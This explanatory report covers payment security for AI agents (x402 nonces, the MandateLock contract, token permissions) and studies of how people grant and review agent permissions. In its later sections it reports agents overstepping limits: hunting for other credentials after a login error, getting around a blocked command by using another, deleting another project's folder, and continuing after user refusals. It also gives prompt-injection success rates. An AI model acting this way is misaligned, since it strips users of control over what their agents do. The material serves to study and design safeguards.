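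A dishonest facilitator, or anyone else who can intercept the signature on its way to the ledger, could instead delay the payment until just before it expires. In the sample, the median time left when a payment went through was 296 seconds, which fits x402's usual limit of five minutes. About 0.6% of the signatures had more than 30 days left. If Alice's agent assumes a delayed payment has failed and signs a replacement without cancelling the first signature or waiting for it to expire, both payments can go through, and she would pay 20 USDC for one report.

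A merchant may confuse two identical orders if it doesn't record which payment belongs to which. If Alice's agent orders two reports at 10 USDC each, a publisher that checks only the recipient and amount could accept one payment for both. The publisher could prevent this by recording which nonce belongs to which order. A study by You and colleagues found that 40.1% of the payments in a subset of its sample overlapped with another payment that had the same payer, recipient and amount. The study also cites earlier research that found most x402 deployments checked only the recipient and amount.

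### How MandateLock works

MandateLock is a small contract that combines the hashed nonce with the recipient-only function. It receives Alice's money and passes it to the publisher in the same transaction, so the facilitator can still submit the payment.

1. Alice approves the mandate, and her wallet calculates the nonce from its terms: nonce = *H*(label, blockchain, lock contract, remaining terms), where *H* is a hash function. The remaining terms include the publisher, amount, time limit, facilitator and order.
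2. Her wallet signs a `receiveWithAuthorization` message for 10 USDC that contains this nonce and names the lock contract as the recipient.
3. The facilitator sends the mandate's terms and the signature to the lock. The lock checks the token, the time and that the caller is the chosen facilitator, then calculates the nonce again.
4. The lock passes the signature to the USDC contract, which transfers 10 USDC to the lock.
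5. The lock checks that it has received exactly 10 USDC, forwards that amount to the publisher and records the order number. If any step fails, the whole transaction fails.

Suppose a dishonest facilitator replaces the publisher's address with its own in step 3. The lock then calculates a different nonce. Alice never signed that nonce, so the USDC contract rejects her signature.

You et al. made 12,000 attempts to settle payments through the lock. It rejected all 10,800 attempts in which they had changed one of the mandate's terms. Of the other 1,200, it accepted only the 233 that a permitted caller submitted within the time limit.

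They also proved that the signature gives no authority beyond the mandate, assuming, among other things, that nobody can forge Alice's signature or find two sets of terms with the same hash, and that the USDC contract keeps behaving as it does now. Like Permit2, the lock can't be upgraded, but USDC's code can change.

MandateLock adds little to the cost of a 10 USDC purchase. It uses 98,084 units of gas, 25% more than an EIP-3009 payment that only the recipient can submit. The extra gas comes mainly from moving the tokens twice and sending more data. At Base's prices in November 2026, each payment cost the facilitator about $0.0009, which is $0.00018 more than without the lock. The increase matters more for the median payment in the sample, where it raises the settlement cost from 13% to 16% of the payment.

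Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, which is already in use, also blocked all nine violations in the tests. Unlike MandateLock, it can hold a payment in escrow and refund it later, but it uses about 54% more gas. It accounted for only 0.5% of the sampled payments.

### Why the wallet shows the wrong name

With MandateLock, Alice's wallet shows the lock's address where she would expect the publisher's. The USDC contract accepts a `receiveWithAuthorization` message only from the recipient named in it. If the publisher has an ordinary account without code, it can't make that call during the facilitator's transaction, so a contract has to receive the money first, and Alice's signature has to name that contract.

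You et al. tested this with MetaMask's browser extension. The approval screen showed the merchant's address for a direct payment, but for a payment through MandateLock it showed the lock's address with the same amount. When they changed only the order, only the nonce changed on the screen.

The merchant's address is also one of the terms inside the nonce, so a request to pay a thief 10 USDC through the lock would look to Alice like a request to pay the publisher, except for one long number. BadgerDAO's users had a similar problem with the spender's address.

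You et al. suggest that wallets could receive the mandate along with the request, calculate the nonce themselves and display the merchant and order that the nonce represents. The signature format would not have to change. They signed 50 mandates with each of two standard signing programs, and all 100 signatures worked.

A publisher could also operate its own receiving contract, so that the screen would show the publisher's address again. Another solution is to use Permit2 and include the merchant as an extra term in the signed message. The researchers' version of this blocked all nine violations and named the merchant in the request, but Alice still had to leave an approval to Permit2 in place.

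### What MandateLock leaves to others

MandateLock depends on a trusted signer, the software that shows Alice the mandate and turns it into the message her key signs. With AP2, the credential provider would be the signer. If the signer displayed one publisher and put another into the nonce, the lock would pay the wrong one. The signer must also confirm that the mandate, wallet and message all refer to the same blockchain. In a test of 16 combinations of network settings, the researchers' software requested a signature only in the two where all the settings matched.

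An honest signer can't protect Alice if someone misleads the agent beforehand. If a web page falsely presents a copycat site as the publisher's, the agent may put the copycat's address in the mandate. If Alice then approves the mandate, the lock pays the copycat exactly 10 USDC. Under AP2, she could prevent this by noticing the wrong name on the trusted surface, or by limiting open mandates to merchants she already knows. MandateLock also can't make the real publisher deliver the report.

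The design covers only single payments of a fixed amount. x402 has another scheme, `upto`, for services that charge by usage. It uses Permit2, according to Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme*. Alice might authorise up to 10 USDC for a data search and pay 6.40 USDC once the seller has measured her usage. The cap limits her loss, but she has to trust the seller's measurement within the cap.

The proof also excludes accounts that run their own code, including ordinary accounts that use EIP-7702. Those accounts have other ways to set limits.

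### Budgets for repeated purchases

If Alice's agent buys data every day, she may not want to sign each payment. A smart account, which is controlled by code, can give the agent a budget instead. *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way for such an account to delegate limited powers through a contract called a delegation manager. x402's *Scheme* lists this delegation method as one way to make an `exact` payment.

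A companion draft, *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), covers the request that Alice sees. An application requests a type of permission from the wallet, such as an allowance of a particular token, and may add an end date. The permission works only for the account named in the request, so a thief would need that account's key as well as a copy of the permission. The wallet must also be able to list every permission that Alice hasn't revoked, a feature that ERC-20 lacks.

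MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* gives the example of an application that may spend up to 10 USDC a day, with the limit resetting each morning. MetaMask also describes a fixed total, such as 50 USDC. The daily limit allows up to 300 USDC over 30 days, and up to 20 USDC within a few minutes if the agent spends just before and just after the reset. The fixed total is firmer, but Alice has to renew it once the agent has spent it.

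Neither amount determines what the agent buys. A misled agent could spend 10 USDC at a copycat site every day until Alice revoked the permission. Smart accounts can add conditions, which MetaMask's *Delegation* calls caveat enforcers. You et al. say these conditions can set the same limits as a mandate if the developer combines them correctly.

Some old weaknesses of token approvals could return in these drafts. The end date is optional, and an application can mark the amount as fixed so that the wallet can't offer Alice a lower one. She can still refuse, as she could when applications asked for unlimited approvals. Isailovic and colleagues recommend that applications request only the permissions they need, with a reasonable end date, but acknowledge that users have to trust their wallet software to enforce the limits. Users also have to trust the delegation manager, because it can call the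 account itself, and a flaw in it could expose more than the 10 USDC budget.

### Card credentials that an issuer checks

A card's issuer can enforce limits on a payment, but a USDC payment has no such enforcer. The credential provider can get a scoped credential for this purchase from the card network instead of giving the agent Alice's card number. You et al. explain that the issuer checks the merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, also gives agents scoped card credentials.

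If a thief copies the credential for Alice's report, the issuer should decline any attempt to use it at another shop or for a larger amount. Under AP2, the merchant's payment processor must also check that the credential belongs to the right checkout. The issuer or merchant can ask Alice to confirm a payment that looks wrong, for example through her banking app, whereas a token contract has no way to get further confirmation from her once she has signed.

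Alice has to rely on the issuer and the payment processor to make these checks, whereas anyone can inspect the code of the USDC contract or MandateLock. The issuer is also no better than a lock contract at noticing that the agent has chosen the wrong report. The payment will normally go through if the merchant, amount and date match what Alice authorised.

She may have more options afterwards, because she can dispute a card payment, while a token transfer is normally final. The mandates and signed receipts that AP2 requires would show what she approved and what the merchant accepted. Those records could help her if the publisher sent the wrong report, but they could count against her if she approved the copycat's checkout. AP2 leaves the rules for settling such disputes to others.

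## Do people understand and check the permissions they grant?

Consent screens and wallet prompts protect Alice only if she reads them. Some of the best data on whether people do comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked most users by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

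A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve those 97, and Anthropic concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The company ran an experiment to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

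Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110.

People also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command, so part of the drop could reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly may also see more prompts.

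The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run for longer. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier account helps with this last problem, because it reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions.

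The fact that most prompts are safe can explain the 97%, but not the testers' 13.6% detection rate. It also makes careful reading less useful, since reading a safe prompt prevents no harm. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user with the testers' detection rate would answer all 1,000 and have about a one-in-seven chance of stopping the dangerous one.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a question about the whole task than with one about a single command. The 39% doesn't measure caution, though, because a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

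### What people say they read

Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

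These figures are hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 13.6%, although the two studies involved different people. Respondents may have overestimated how careful they are, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding what it will do.

About 77% of practitioners also said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. That makes sense for preventing the deletion of a database, but read access was all the intruder needed to copy Cloudflare's support cases. Most respondents would never knowingly share sensitive data, but they may not be able to tell from a request to read a folder that one of its files contains a password.

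Users who refuse a request may not know whether the agent has complied, either. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal.

People outside the software industry often share more than an agent needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about what data it could share, and five of the questions included data that the task didn't require. The researchers asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them that the assistant might request too much.

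Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Understanding the request made them much less likely to share the data, but often didn't stop them.

### Showing effects instead of commands

Many permission prompts give people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

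User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not make the command's effect clear. Some reports fell into both groups. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation command, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so a user who reads only the prompt can't tell what it will do. Because people seldom report tasks that went well, these numbers don't measure how often agents cause harm.

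The researchers built YoloFS, a system that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area so the user can review the changed files before making them permanent. YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

YoloFS is a file system that holds an agent's changes for the user to review. Agents using it noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed fewer responses from the user. But someone still has to read the final list of changes, and a file system can't hold back an email that the agent sends through another service.

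Wallets can make a request easier to understand with transaction simulation, which runs the proposed transaction against a copy of the ledger and previews the result. For Alice's swap, the preview might show 100 USDC leaving her account and some ether arriving. But an approval moves no tokens, so a preview that lists only balance changes would show no loss even if the approval were unlimited. The preview also has to show the new allowance. Even then, it can't show when someone will use that allowance or how many tokens Alice will hold by then.

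Clear signing translates the request into plain language instead of predicting its result. The ERC-7730 standard lets people describe a contract's functions and fields in a file that wallets can read. Alice might then see "Allow this exchange to spend 100 USDC" instead of a string of code. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* explains that anyone can submit a description. Independent reviewers can vouch for its accuracy under a second standard, ERC-8176, and each wallet decides whom to trust. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing*, the company introduced the approach in 2023 and handed it to the Ethereum Foundation on 12 May 2026.

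Wallets can use the descriptions with existing contracts, but the research firm Four Pillars notes that coverage is voluntary and that the standard does not guarantee safety. BadgerDAO's attacker asked users for a genuine approval, so even with an accurate translation, they would have had to notice that the spender was wrong. A translation also cannot recover information that the message contains only as a hash, such as the merchant in a MandateLock payment.

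*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) compared a prototype that explained signatures in plain language with an ordinary wallet. Among the 128 participants, those who used the prototype identified risky signatures more accurately. This supports the idea behind clear signing, but the prototype is not ERC-7730. A comparable test of transaction simulation is harder to find.

Even a readable warning may fail in everyday use. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* cites research showing that many wallet users routinely click through prompts, and that even experienced users rely on a familiar interface or brand. The spending-cap suggestion that Guan and colleagues tested can still reduce the amount at risk when the user doesn't recognise an attack.

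### Four consent designs

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. They classified each system by how users state what they want, how the software turns that into a rule, and how it checks the agent's actions. These categories help distinguish four common designs.

| Design | What the user provides | How it becomes a rule | What checks each action |
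|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | A decision about one action | It doesn't | The user |
| Remembered permission | A fixed choice, such as "Always" or "Never" | The software stores the choice | Ordinary code |
| Rules set in advance | Rules in a fixed format or plain language | Ordinary code or a language model translates them | Usually ordinary code |
| Automatic review | Often only the task | A language model infers what the user would allow | A language model |

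Commercial agents often combine these designs, and users can't always tell which one applies. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. According to the browser's records, the software had marked the action as not needing approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make sure Claude asked every time.

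They also found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but reopening an old session restored it. To block access, the user had to uninstall the app or use the operating system's controls. By comparison, Alice can revoke an ERC-20 allowance at any time.

Most of the commercial agents let users change their permissions in some way, but only six of the 21 research proposals clearly did. The commercial agents change quickly, so the individual faults may not last.

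### How "Always Allow" recreates a standing permission

Suppose Alice asks an agent to answer a customer's question about prices. The agent tries to search her sales folder, and a prompt offers "Allow Once" or "Always Allow". She chooses "Always Allow" to avoid further interruptions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stored permission may name only the search tool, not the folder. In that case, the agent can later search her whole home directory without another prompt. If she has also permanently allowed the email tool, it can also email what it finds to anyone.

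Alice has granted something close to an unlimited token approval. She agreed to one action, but the permission covers many others and remains after the task is done. The main benefit of both kinds of permission is avoiding the next prompt.

The wording of a remembered permission can also hide how broad it is. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt includes an option to skip future requests for `sed -i`, a command that can edit other files too. Similarly, the exchange Curve appeared to request 10 USDT when it was actually requesting an unlimited approval.

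Such permissions are common in Claude Code. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is almost as permissive because these programs can run whatever code the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

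Li and colleagues designed ConLeash to remember narrower permissions. It describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does. When the agent asks to search for prices, ConLeash can let Alice allow searches of either one file or the sales folder. Later searches within that limit run without a prompt, but a search of her home directory triggers a new prompt.

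The researchers tested ConLeash on 16 people, nine of whom used AI agents daily. Before the test, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Each participant then completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts.

Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, which limited each one, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. These results are weak evidence of how people would use it at work, because the sample was small and the sessions were short. The 13.3% is also surprisingly low for people who say they habitually click "Always Allow", perhaps because six tasks don't produce much fatigue.

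A second test used 50 real work sessions from six developers. The researchers replayed 1,435 tool calls and found 291 that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Method | Calls caught out of 291 |
|---|---|
| "Always Allow" | 0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 (2.1%) |
| ConLeash | 278 (95.5%) |

"Always Allow" had to score zero because it never asks again. For auto mode's 2.1%, the researchers counted any call outside the earlier permission, which is the definition ConLeash is built on, and many such calls may be harmless. Auto mode checks for harmful actions instead, so its score doesn't mean that it misses 98% of them. In one session, though, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed it because deleting a local file looked like ordinary work.

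ConLeash can be slow because the language model it uses takes about 4.7 seconds to describe each call, unless the system has prepared the description in advance. It also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so its permissions, though narrower than "Always Allow", can still last longer than needed.

### When people write their own rules

If people stop reading prompts, having them set rules before the agent starts might help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

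One group approved or rejected every action. A second let a language model handle some actions and answered prompts about the rest. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Result | Asked every time | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
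| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", leaving those decisions for later, and set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

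A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two of the unrequested actions without affecting any necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants didn't know what the assistant would ask for, so keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible.

People sometimes welcome actions they didn't request. When an "ask" rule prompted participants to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight, all of them approved it, and some people may also have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The simulation involved no real money or messages, which makes approval easier. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. The result was similar without them, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the group that answered every prompt was reliable.

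Rules may work better when people know exactly what they want to protect. In Li and colleagues' ConLeash study, participants wrote restrictions for particular tasks, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 restrictions, and the failures came from vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". A rule about one tax form is easier to commit to than a rule about every message an assistant might send, though neither study directly compared narrow rules with broad ones.

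### What automatic review leaves to the user

In Yan's automatic group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions for the user, but participants approved 46% of them. Even a reviewer that detects every problem can prevent only some of them if a person makes the final decision.

Claude Code's auto mode usually doesn't ask the user to approve actions. Some actions, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, run without review. For others, a fast check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders the blocked actions. Anthropic gives these checks the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This makes it harder for the agent's arguments or instructions hidden on a web page to get an action approved.

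When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. The user has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The rules cover an agent that hits a login error and starts searching for other credentials, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

Auto mode still makes mistakes. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

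The published rates come from different tests, but they can roughly illustrate what automatic review changes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and ten are dangerous. If Alice answers every prompt and catches dangerous actions at the testers' rate of 13.6%, she stops one or two of the ten. Auto mode, with an 89% detection rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, stops about nine and wrongly blocks about four safe actions. But if it passed those nine to Alice and she approved 46% of them, only about five would remain blocked.

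Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, the benefit of automatic review depended heavily on the underlying model. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attack attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which left little for the reviewer to improve. With auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable, and automatic review in Codex reduced the share of successful attacks from 19% to 5.8%.

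Software could also predict what a particular user would choose. Wu and colleagues built a system that matched participants' decisions about sharing data 85.1% of the time. But participants often shared more than necessary, so accurate predictions could reproduce their mistakes. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

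Users still have to define what the reviewer should protect. In auto mode, they can list the code repositories and services they trust and the actions they never want to allow. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for many users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Fewer prompts might help people read the remaining ones more carefully. The decline from 17% to 5% during a session is some evidence for this, but even 17% is too low for a person's approval to be the only safeguard.

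### Matching the design to the action

A prompt is most useful for a rare and serious action that Alice can judge from the information on the screen. If her agent asks to send an invoice to a new address, she may recognise that the address is wrong. But if the agent also asks before opening each invoice, she will probably stop reading the prompts before the important one arrives.

A remembered permission suits an action that a user expects to repeat, as long as the permission includes the details that matter. For example, permission to email Bob his own invoices until the end of the month would avoid most prompts without letting the agent email everyone.

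If a user never wants an agent to do something, such as delete her mailbox, a fixed rule against it is better than "ask". Ordinary code can enforce the rule however tired she is and whatever the agent has read. The rule is harder to enforce when the agent can run shell commands. Zhong and colleagues found that agents got around a restriction on one command by using another.

Automatic review is most useful for actions that nobody anticipated when setting the rules. It relies on a guess about what the user intended, so the agent's credentials should limit the damage a wrong guess can do.
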